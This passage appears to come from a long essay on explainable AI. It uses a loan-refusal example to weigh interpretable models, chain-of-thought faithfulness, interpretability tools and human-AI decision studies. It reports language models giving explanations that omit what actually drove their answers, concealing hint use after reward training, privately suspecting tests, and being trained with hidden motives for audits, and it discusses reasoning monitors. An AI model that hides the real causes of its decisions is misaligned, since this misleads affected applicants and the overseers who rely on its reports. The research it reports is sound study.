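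Fleisher argues that LIME's simplifications can serve the same purpose. A linear model is simple enough to follow. Setting a feature's influence to zero signals that the feature made no important difference. LIME also looks only at small changes, which are the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make. Some may worry that we can't be sure LIME's description of the network is true. Fleisher replies that we are in much the same position with subatomic particles and the climate. We judge models of those by how well they fit the evidence and what they can predict, and we can judge LIME's models the same way.

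I think this succeeds against the claim that a simplified explanation must be fake, but the comparison with science also shows what is missing.

Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate and can then switch to a better equation, but the applicant gets no such warning. A line fitted to small changes around her own case is accurate for those changes but misleading about the larger one she cares about. It would give her 20 points for a full improvement in income and 10 for a full improvement in debt, which implies that she needs both in full to reach 50. But the score rises faster once she is past the halfway point, and a full improvement in income with a quarter of the improvement in debt would be enough.

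Fleisher accepts that many current uses of these methods may not be well supported, and mentions that the methods disagree with each other. By his standard, an explanation has failed if its main reason changes from one run to the next. An explanation would deserve some trust if it stayed the same across runs and correctly predicted what the network does with altered applications, even though it leaves out most of the network.

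### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. In her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, she recommends models that people can read directly and calls it a myth that these must be less accurate.

Interpretable models have improved a lot since the days of the short scorecard. A generalised additive model has the form

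score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

where each f is a curve that anyone can plot, showing for example how many points each level of income earns. In a model like this, income is worth the same to everybody whatever their debts. That makes it easy to explain, but it can't reproduce the loan example. If it matches the three refused applicants, it has to give the fourth 50 points instead of 80. An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, gets round this by adding terms for a limited number of pairs. One term for income and debt together would be enough here, and the bank could print the whole model on a postcard.

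The evidence on whether interpretable models are less accurate depends heavily on the data and on which models researchers compare. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate.

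A larger comparison is less favourable to Rudin. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets and rated them like chess players, by how often each beat the others. When the models were tuned and several versions of each were combined, the best neural network scored 1569, a leading tree-based model 1532, the EBM 1292 and a linear model 919. At those ratings, the network should beat the EBM on about five out of six datasets.

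Erickson and colleagues also report how large the wins were, which a rating based on wins doesn't show. On average, the best model for a dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's, 6.4% lower than the top network's and 30.6% lower than the linear model's. So the EBM gives up some accuracy, but much less than the linear model. There may still be no strict trade-off, because an average loss can include many datasets with no loss.

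Opaque models are also improving. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained for use on new tables. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model. A bank that found no difference between an interpretable model and XGBoost a few years ago might find one now.

Interpretable models are borrowing from deep learning in turn. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the network's internal numbers as features, only a few of which are active at a time. On seven datasets, its scores ranged from very slightly better than XGBoost's to 0.064 worse, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Plain logistic regression was 0.015 behind XGBoost on one of those datasets and 0.616 behind on another. People tend to test their own inventions on favourable terms, so the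 new network's results need confirming. But the range for logistic regression shows how little a particular bank can learn from an average across datasets.

The bank will therefore have to try several models on its own data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and a method that searches for formulas did best fairly consistently. For sorting cases into two classes, such as borrowers who will and won't default, no method was reliably ahead, and the characteristics of a dataset did little to predict which would do best. The study also found that the methods that do the most to keep a model small take much longer to train, although this may not matter to a lender that retrains once a month.

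For lending, Rudin's advice seems a good starting point. A bank that wants to use an opaque model could first measure how much accuracy it would lose with the best interpretable one, and then say openly what it is giving up, as Babic and Cohen recommend. An interpretable model with hundreds of curves isn't easy to read, but the bank can still look up each applicant's points rather than estimate them.

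The advice is much harder to follow for images, speech and text. Unlike an income, a single pixel of an X-ray means almost nothing by itself, so a curve showing how many points each pixel earns would be useless to a doctor even if the model worked. Fleisher notes that many developers find deep networks significantly more accurate at tasks such as visual recognition and translation. Anyone who needs a system for such tasks has to choose between a network that can be explained only imperfectly and a considerably less accurate model.

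## Can a language model say why it gave an answer?

Attribution and counterfactual methods produce numbers or altered inputs, which somebody then has to put into words. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can write the words itself. If the bank used one as its loan officer, the refused applicant could ask why and get a paragraph about her debts within seconds. That looks like the explanation lawmakers and philosophers have been asking for.

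But a language model writes the paragraph explaining its refusal in the same way as all its other text, roughly one word at a time, computing each word from the text so far. Training has pushed it towards text that resembles human explanations or that people rate highly. The reasons it writes may have produced the refusal, but nothing in this process guarantees that they did.

Many recent models also write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This working is more likely to be a faithful explanation than reasons written afterwards, because the model computes its answer partly from it. The answer can still depend on something in the application that is missing from the working.

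### Refused for an unmentioned reason

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion. They then looked for factors that shifted decisions but that a model cited in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

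Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Both had the same debt-to-income ratio, but in its reasoning the model treated this ratio as decisive in the first and as outweighed by good credit in the second. Neither answer gave religion as a reason. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. Five of the seven models favoured women by about two or three percentage points without citing gender, and some favoured formal writing or good English.

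These effects are small, and for most applicants religion would have made no difference. A language model wrote the altered applications, so some pairs may also differ in ways the researchers didn't intend, although they discarded 42% of their candidate factors in a quality check. The example is still worrying, because an applicant sees only her own letter. Her file does show debts, and debt is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, so she would have no reason to suspect anything unless she could read the letter that the other version of her application would have received.

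### Testing models with hints

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran a well-known test of this kind in 2025. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated it with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a longer explanation was not a sign of a more complete one. When training rewarded models for their answers and they learned to exploit hints more, they acknowledged doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

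Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of its cases, almost twice its rate in the earlier test, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the criterion for an acknowledgement was looser.

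The criterion for deciding whether a chain of thought acknowledged a hint matters a great deal. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words, such as "professor", then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
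|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer improperly | 79.4% | 88.4% |

These differences are so large that a bank can't judge how faithful its model is from a single percentage. In the Claude judge's column, models seem more likely to acknowledge a suspicious hint than ordinary social pressure, but the other column doesn't show the same pattern.

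In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question would normally leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the reason, if the bank forwards only the model's final answer, the applicant may never see the one passage that mentions what changed the decision.

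*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a good argument for it, and that argument might then produce the answer. The chain of thought would be incomplete but accurate. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a fabrication, but it doesn't help much in the loan case, where the omitted factor is the one the applicant would most want to know about.

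Hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead used ordinary questions, asking models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave plausible arguments each time. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% in one commercial model, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Those last two models did badly with hints, so a model can answer plain factual questions consistently and still leave out what influenced it.

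Another approach is to delete a step of the model's working and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models this way. Deleting a step changed the answers of general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 less than 18% of the time. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, the figure was 74–88% on five tasks but 24% on medical questions. A step that makes no difference isn't necessarily false, since the model may have another way to reach the same answer. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model that can judge a loan application without reasoning in writing may therefore give reasons that did not affect its decision.

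### How Claude adds 36 and 59

All of these tests treat the model as a black box. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to find the parts of a network that carry particular concepts, and the steps by which those parts produce an output. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, turns a network's internal numbers, or activations, into features. The features come without names. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, a person or another model has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most and work out what they have in common.

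In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) linked such features into pathways inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Anthropic's summary of this work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), gives the example of asking for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Features for Texas become active before the model answers Austin. When the researchers replaced these with California features, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence for a causal explanation, because changing the intermediate step changed the result.

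The researchers also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the total while another, running at the same time, works out the last digit precisely. A total in the nineties that ends in 5 has to be 95. But when someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

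The schoolbook method justifies the answer, since anyone can use it to check that 95 is right, but it isn't what caused the model to write 95. This mismatch does little harm in arithmetic. The refused applicant has no comparable way to check that her refusal was right, so it matters much more to her that the stated reason is the real one.

Tracing can also help show whether a model used the steps it describes. When the model found the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes described doing a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that led to that answer.

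In 2025, it took a few hours of human effort to understand the pathways for a prompt of only tens of words, while a loan application with bank statements attached could run to thousands. The method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it showed may have come from the tools rather than the model.

### Can a model observe its own states?

Explaining an answer would take much less work if the model could observe and report its own internal processes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether Claude models can do this. To inject a concept such as capital letters, Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it read text in capitals, subtracted its activations on a comparison text, and added the difference to its activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.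 When he injected the concept at the right place and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time, before they had written anything that could have revealed the concept to them.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show self-monitoring, because a model might only detect that something is unusual. They added a condition in which they pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without changing its activations. Four publicly available models often still reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which may do better. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable. It found that altering a model's hidden activations changed its reports even when the visible text stayed the same.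 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed.

Even the favourable results fall far short of what the applicant needs. Lindsey warns that models still usually fail and may make up the details they add to a correct report. Noticing that a concept is present is also much easier than knowing which of many facts in an application decided the outcome.

### Translating activations into English

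In May 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which presents a method for reading a model's activations that doesn't rely on the model's willingness or ability to report them. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary English and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction is supposed to indicate a better description.

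Anthropic has used the method on some of its most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, the descriptions indicated 16% of the time that the model suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. In another experiment, researchers trained a small Claude model to have a hidden motive. Auditors who used the descriptions identified the motive in only 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without them.

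The descriptions can be wrong too. Some mention details that aren't in the text the model was reading, and a false claim about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long conversation.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims and improved the method in several other ways, using a small public model called Qwen3-8B. They also gave the method a hint test, in which the model saw 30 questions with the right answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they checked whether the description of its activations could show if the square had misled it. Most of their other scores rose as they improved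 the method, but the score on this test did not.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a broader test. They collected odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and ran experiments to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce in 26 of 30 attempts, because the names of the program's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

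They then asked another AI system to predict whether such a change would alter the model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's new method, than with the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The output of Anthropic's method explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered behaviour.

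This helps explain why a readable description may not be an explanation. A description of the loan model's activations might show that they encoded the applicant's religion, but they probably also encoded her name and street, and she wants to know which of these affected the decision. However, Karvonen and colleagues only let the tools read activations, not change them, so their result doesn't count against experiments that do change them, like the one that replaced Texas with California.

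Training was more successful. Models trained on the results of such experiments became considerably better at predicting whether a given change would alter their own answers, even in settings they had not been trained on. Training them to explain their behaviour freely gave mixed results. A bank's model may therefore learn to answer "Would you have approved her with half the debt?" before it can reliably answer "Why did you refuse her?"

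### Why developers want to read their models

Developers also want explanations because a model about to deceive its users or sabotage a task might show signs of it in its reasoning or activations before it does any harm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that models that reason in human language offer a chance to catch an intention to misbehave. They admit that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile, so they ask developers to consider how development decisions affect it. Anthropic hopes that interpretability will eventually let people check whether a model shares human values and deserves their trust.

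Governments have a similar interest. DARPA started its programme so that military users would know when to rely on a system. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues on legal and political grounds that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability and that progress in capability must not reduce scrutiny.

Unfaithfulness is more tolerable in safety monitoring than in a letter to an applicant. A monitor that caught 60% of dangerous plans would be well worth having, but a bank whose letters were true only 60% of the time would misinform 40% of the people it refused. Even for safety, written reasoning may be getting less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that developers need methods beyond reading it.

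Some researchers prefer partial tools that demonstrably help with a particular job to a complete account of a network. Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. All three tools they tested had previously helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so success at that task is weak evidence that a tool will explain behaviour nobody planted. The two approaches are compatible, since a tool can help people spot problems long before anyone understands the whole network. But judging tools by their practical use seems right for a regulator who needs to know what a lender's model does this year.

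### What the applicant could use

If the research succeeded completely, the bank could send the applicant a faithful trace of how the model reached its refusal. The trace might list thousands of features and the connections between them, and she would learn almost nothing from it. Someone would have to summarise it and check that the summary was true. She could understand the model's own rationale, but it may be false. A US lender that copied that rationale into a refusal letter would risk breaking the rule that the stated reasons must be the real ones.

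The bank could instead treat the rationale as a hypothesis and test it. Suppose the model refuses her in 24 out of 30 runs on the same application and gives her debts as the reason. If halving her debts in the file cuts the refusals to 3, debt was a cause. If the model still refuses her 24 times, the rationale is wrong, even if it sounds sensible. The bank should also change details that ought not to matter, such as her religion. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, costs one or two dollars.

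Such tests can miss a factor that nobody thinks to change, but they can reveal something the rationale would leave out. In this example, the model approved the same application 6 times out of 30, so she was refused partly by chance. The bank can make the model's output repeatable, but a trivial rewording of her application might still reverse the decision.

It could also keep the language model from making the decision. Young describes a method in which a model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program gives the answer, so anyone can read the actual steps that produced it. This doesn't work for open-ended questions, but a loan decision isn't open-ended. The language model could copy her income and debts from her documents into a simple scorecard, and her score would determine the decision. If the model misread a figure, she could find the mistake by comparing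 the letter with her payslip.

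## If a system is accurate, is an explanation still needed?

A bank that uses a simple scorecard to decide on loans can explain every refusal, but a more accurate system might turn away fewer people who would have repaid. In a hospital, a less accurate system can lead to deaths. Some philosophers therefore argue that decision-makers should use the most accurate system they can get, even if nobody can explain its outputs.

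### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. He contrasts doctors with structural engineers, who understand the forces on a bridge well enough to justify each choice in its design. Doctors seldom know that much about the body. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors used both drugs because experience showed that the drugs helped.

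London adds that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers also expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped a trial of these supplements early because the people taking them got more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group.

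London concludes that testing whether something works matters more than explaining why it should. If a hospital chooses a less accurate diagnostic tool because its doctors can follow the reasoning, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need. Without some benefit to offset those harms, he considers a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". (How much accuracy a simpler model really costs varies a lot with the data.)

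In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing an opaque system's results if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A high test score is only part of the evidence for reliability. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test, it would not count as reliable, because expert knowledge suggests that faces don't indicate criminality.

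Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation tools can justify trust. If a doctor uses a second program to explain what the black box did, she needs a reason to trust that program, which may be just as opaque. But by their own standard, she doesn't need to see inside the second program either, as long as tests show that it correctly predicts how the black box responds to changed inputs.

Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor in acting on an algorithm's recommendation. For instance, a doctor could be right to believe that chemotherapy would give a patient two more months and still have to ask whether the patient wants them.

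Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people can get what they want from interpretability in other ways. In Buijsman's summary, Krishnan considers three goals. The first is to justify relying on a system, for which she argues reliability is enough. The second is to detect discrimination, which developers can do by comparing outcomes across groups, as the journalists who investigated COMPAS did. The third is to combine a person's judgement with the model's when they disagree. Krishnan suggests that knowing which features the model considered is enough for this.

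### Accurate at what?

These arguments depend on having a good measure of accuracy. London discusses a case in which Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. The prediction was therefore correct for patients who got that care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk.

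Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read, because they could then change the weight it gave to asthma. A defender of accuracy can rightly reply that the network was accurate at predicting deaths under existing care, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who needs care. But someone has to notice that difference before patients come to harm. A doctor who can see that a model treats asthma as lowering the risk of death has an obvious reason to ask why.

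Lending has a similar problem. A bank finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Suppose its model wrongly refuses almost everyone with a short credit history. The bank's records could still show very few defaults, which would make the model look accurate. With an explanation, the bank would know which rule to test, perhaps by lending to some of these applicants and seeing whether they repay, though the explanation alone would not prove that the refusals were mistakes.

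### When a person has the last word

Buijsman raises a different objection, meant to persuade even people who care only about outcomes. High-risk systems rarely act alone. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of them, and organisations often provide it by having the system advise a person who makes the final decision. The outcome then depends on the accuracy of the person and the system together, which could be much lower than the system's own accuracy if people ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

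One of Buijsman's main examples comes from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, 2023). Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own, with a small bonus for every correct decision. The AI was 86% accurate, but in the group that saw its advice without explanations, accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. Buijsman concludes that participants wasted the help of a much more accurate adviser.

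The experiment doesn't show this, because Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was right about only half of them. The AI was 86% accurate on reviews in general, but following its advice every time on these 16 would have given participants a score of 50%, so they were right to be wary. The useful finding is that they could hardly tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and in 28% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong.

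In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested professionals on a more realistic task. He hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates who were good at maths. The candidates' details came from an international survey that had tested adults' skills, so he knew which candidates were good at maths. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AI aids, and told those with an aid roughly how accurate it was. The table shows their results on the 32 applications that counted, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

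| Accuracy of the aid | Recruiters' accuracy | Advice followed | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 72% | – | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua's explanation is that a good aid makes recruiters "fall asleep at the wheel". Recruiters with the 85% accurate aid did follow it more often and spend less time on each application than those with the 75% accurate aid. But the group with the worse aid was only one percentage point more accurate, which could easily be chance. Its lead was clearer on a score that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, though even that result was borderline. Both groups did slightly better than recruiters with no aid.

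The bottom row supports Buijsman better than the comparison he cites does. Recruiters who were told that the aid was right more than 99% of the time still overruled it often enough to get 15% of their decisions wrong.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same experiment. Recruiters using an 85% accurate aid were right only about 74% of the time, so he would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the difference between the two aids would replicate. The descriptions recruiters read differed in several small ways, such as whether the aid had performed "well" or "very well", and nobody can tell which mattered.

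If only outcomes matter, Collins's solution is hard to reject when a task has a right answer and the system has passed good tests. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against using it. His objection therefore applies mainly where a person has to stay involved, either because the law requires it or because the system lacks some of the relevant information.

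That second condition matters in practice. Buijsman cites a 2023 study of 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. Compared with consultants working alone, those with GPT-4 did 40% better at inventing new products, but 23% worse on a business problem where the model lacked some of the context. Those who had a short training session on GPT-4 did worse than those who hadn't, probably because they copied its answers more readily.

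### Do explanations help people judge the advice?

A useful explanation would make people more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice. If it only makes the system more persuasive, it will help when the system is right and cause harm when it is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues gave a second group the same hotel reviews with the important words highlighted by LIME, the method that fits a simple model around a single case. They switched to the AI's answer in 39% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, up from 30% in the first group. They gave in to wrong advice in 31% of cases, compared with 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3% after the advice, while the first group's fell. The benefit is real but small, since the two groups' final scores were not significantly different and neither group did significantly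 better with the AI than without it.

Other studies are less encouraging. Buijsman cites four in which feature importance scores or counterfactuals made little or no difference to how much people relied on a system or how well they performed. One of these studies was on doctors' prescribing decisions. Krishnan's suggestion that people only need to know which features the model considered therefore looks doubtful. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed another experiment with hotel reviews and found that telling people how accurate the AI was helped them more than showing them heatmaps of the important words. That fits the view that a track record is worth more than an explanation. However, people don't use track records very well either. In a 2019 study by Ming Yin and colleagues, also cited by Buijsman, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time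 when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

Recent studies of explanations in ordinary language have found the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased how often people relied on advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. But explanations didn't help people catch mistakes. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which is not a significant difference. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment on language models in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

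Buijsman replies that participants in the disappointing studies probably hadn't understood the system, since those who saw explanations were usually no better at predicting what it would do with a new case. If so, the experiments show that current methods fail to explain, but they provide little evidence about how real understanding would affect decisions. This is reasonable, but it means that his case for explanations depends partly on methods that don't exist yet. A fair test would measure whether an explanation that improves people's predictions also improves their decisions.

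He also points to a few successes. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023, and Sander de Jong and colleagues in 2025, designed explanations for a particular task so that people could easily check the AI's answer. People followed wrong advice less often, and overall performance improved. A loan officer might benefit too. Told only that missed payments counted heavily against the applicant, the officer has to trust this or search the file. But if the explanation lists two missed payments in March, the officer can see from the bank statement that one of them belongs to somebody else.

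But an explanation can be easy to check without being faithful. Claude, for example, explained how it added 36 and 59 by describing the method taught in school, which was not the method it had used. These successes may therefore support giving decision-makers a justification they can check more than a true account of what caused the output, though the refused applicant would still need the true account.

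Explanations may be more valuable when a system gets worse over time. In a 2024 study by Nicolas Spatola that Buijsman cites, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it after it started making more mistakes. Buijsman argues that explanations can also help developers correct a system. Tesla's software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the highway. Many errors have less obvious causes. He admits that even a developer who knows the cause can often do little except retrain the model on different data.

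### Arguing with the machine

People who judge hotel reviews for a small bonus have little reason to care how the AI reached its answer, but a doctor may care a great deal. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Critical Engagement* that transparent systems let doctors treat a recommendation somewhat like a colleague's opinion, by examining the reasons for it and deciding whether to change their minds.

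In their example, a doctor plans one treatment and the AI recommends another. She sees that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into this, and learns of a genetic disposition she had overlooked. She could have got the same result for this patient by obeying an opaque system, but now she knows something she can use with her next patient. She could also notice if the system had linked ethnicity to the disease by mistake.

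Lim and colleagues claim only that this gives hospitals a reason to prefer transparent systems, and that greater accuracy or efficiency could outweigh it. They also require an explanation to match closely what the model did, and accept that this may be impossible for the most powerful models. A doctor who learns from an unfaithful explanation could come to believe in a risk factor that the model never used. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues more optimistically that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. The study of prescribing decisions that Buijsman cites suggests that they don't always do so.

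Neither argument implies that hospitals should ban opaque systems. Blackman's 2025 review of the medical debate similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### Robbins on outputs people can check

Robbins argued in 2019 that explicability was a misdirected principle, and *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) makes a more specific case against explanation methods. Its first question is whether anyone can check an output independently. If an algorithm classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can settle the question with a biopsy, so learning that the algorithm reacted to the edge of the mole gives the doctor no further control.

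An explanation may still help researchers by revealing an unexpected feature that suggests a hypothesis about skin cancer. They could then test the hypothesis without knowing whether the explanation was exactly right. Lim and colleagues describe a similar case in which an AI's predictions for cardiac arrest patients pointed to the importance of creatinine, a substance in the blood, and led to a new score for deciding whom to treat with a form of life support. Robbins considers this value epistemic rather than ethical.

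The biopsy example works only when the algorithm flags a mole as suspicious. If it wrongly classifies a cancerous mole as harmless, the doctor will probably send the patient home, and nobody will discover the mistake until the cancer has grown. An explanation might make a careful doctor look again, but it could also reassure her wrongly, so the hospital would have to test which happens more often.

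Other outputs can't be checked independently. When an algorithm picks someone as the best candidate for a job, her later success doesn't prove that the choice was right, because someone it rejected might have done better. Robbins puts loan decisions in this group too. He accepts that people need to judge the reasons behind such decisions, but denies that tools like SHAP and LIME can supply those reasons. He compares using one to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. A model may also rely on a combination of features that stands in for race and that no human could recognise or name. Robbins would therefore avoid black-box models whenever people need to understand the decision.

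Robbins is right that an explanation that shows no bias can't prove that a model is unbiased, but explanations can still have ethical value. Even an unreliable explanation tool can help a bank decide what to test, such as the effect of an applicant's postcode, and Robbins himself thinks cancer researchers could use one in this way.

### Giving the AI a different job

Buijsman would leave many opaque systems unexplained and change what people use them for. He thinks problems arise when an AI's output has nearly the same content as the final decision, so the person can only accept or reject it. If the AI does something else, the person can make the decision and explain it without mentioning the AI.

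One of his examples is a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than telling doctors whether a patient has sepsis. The doctors make the diagnosis from test results they understand. Another example comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally examine each scan. Researchers replaced one of them with an AI that worked independently, and called a woman back for more tests if either the radiologist or the AI flagged her scan. This saved a lot of work and found more cancers.

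Some general evidence supports keeping the person's judgement separate from the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which uses data from several earlier experiments, reports that combining independent human and AI judgements increases accuracy. The person doesn't see the AI's answer first, so it can't make them complacent or distrustful.

Buijsman's last example is a health insurer that uses an AI to screen claims. The insurer automatically pays claims with a high enough score and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without the AI's help and pay many of them. An employee can therefore tell each customer whose claim is rejected why.

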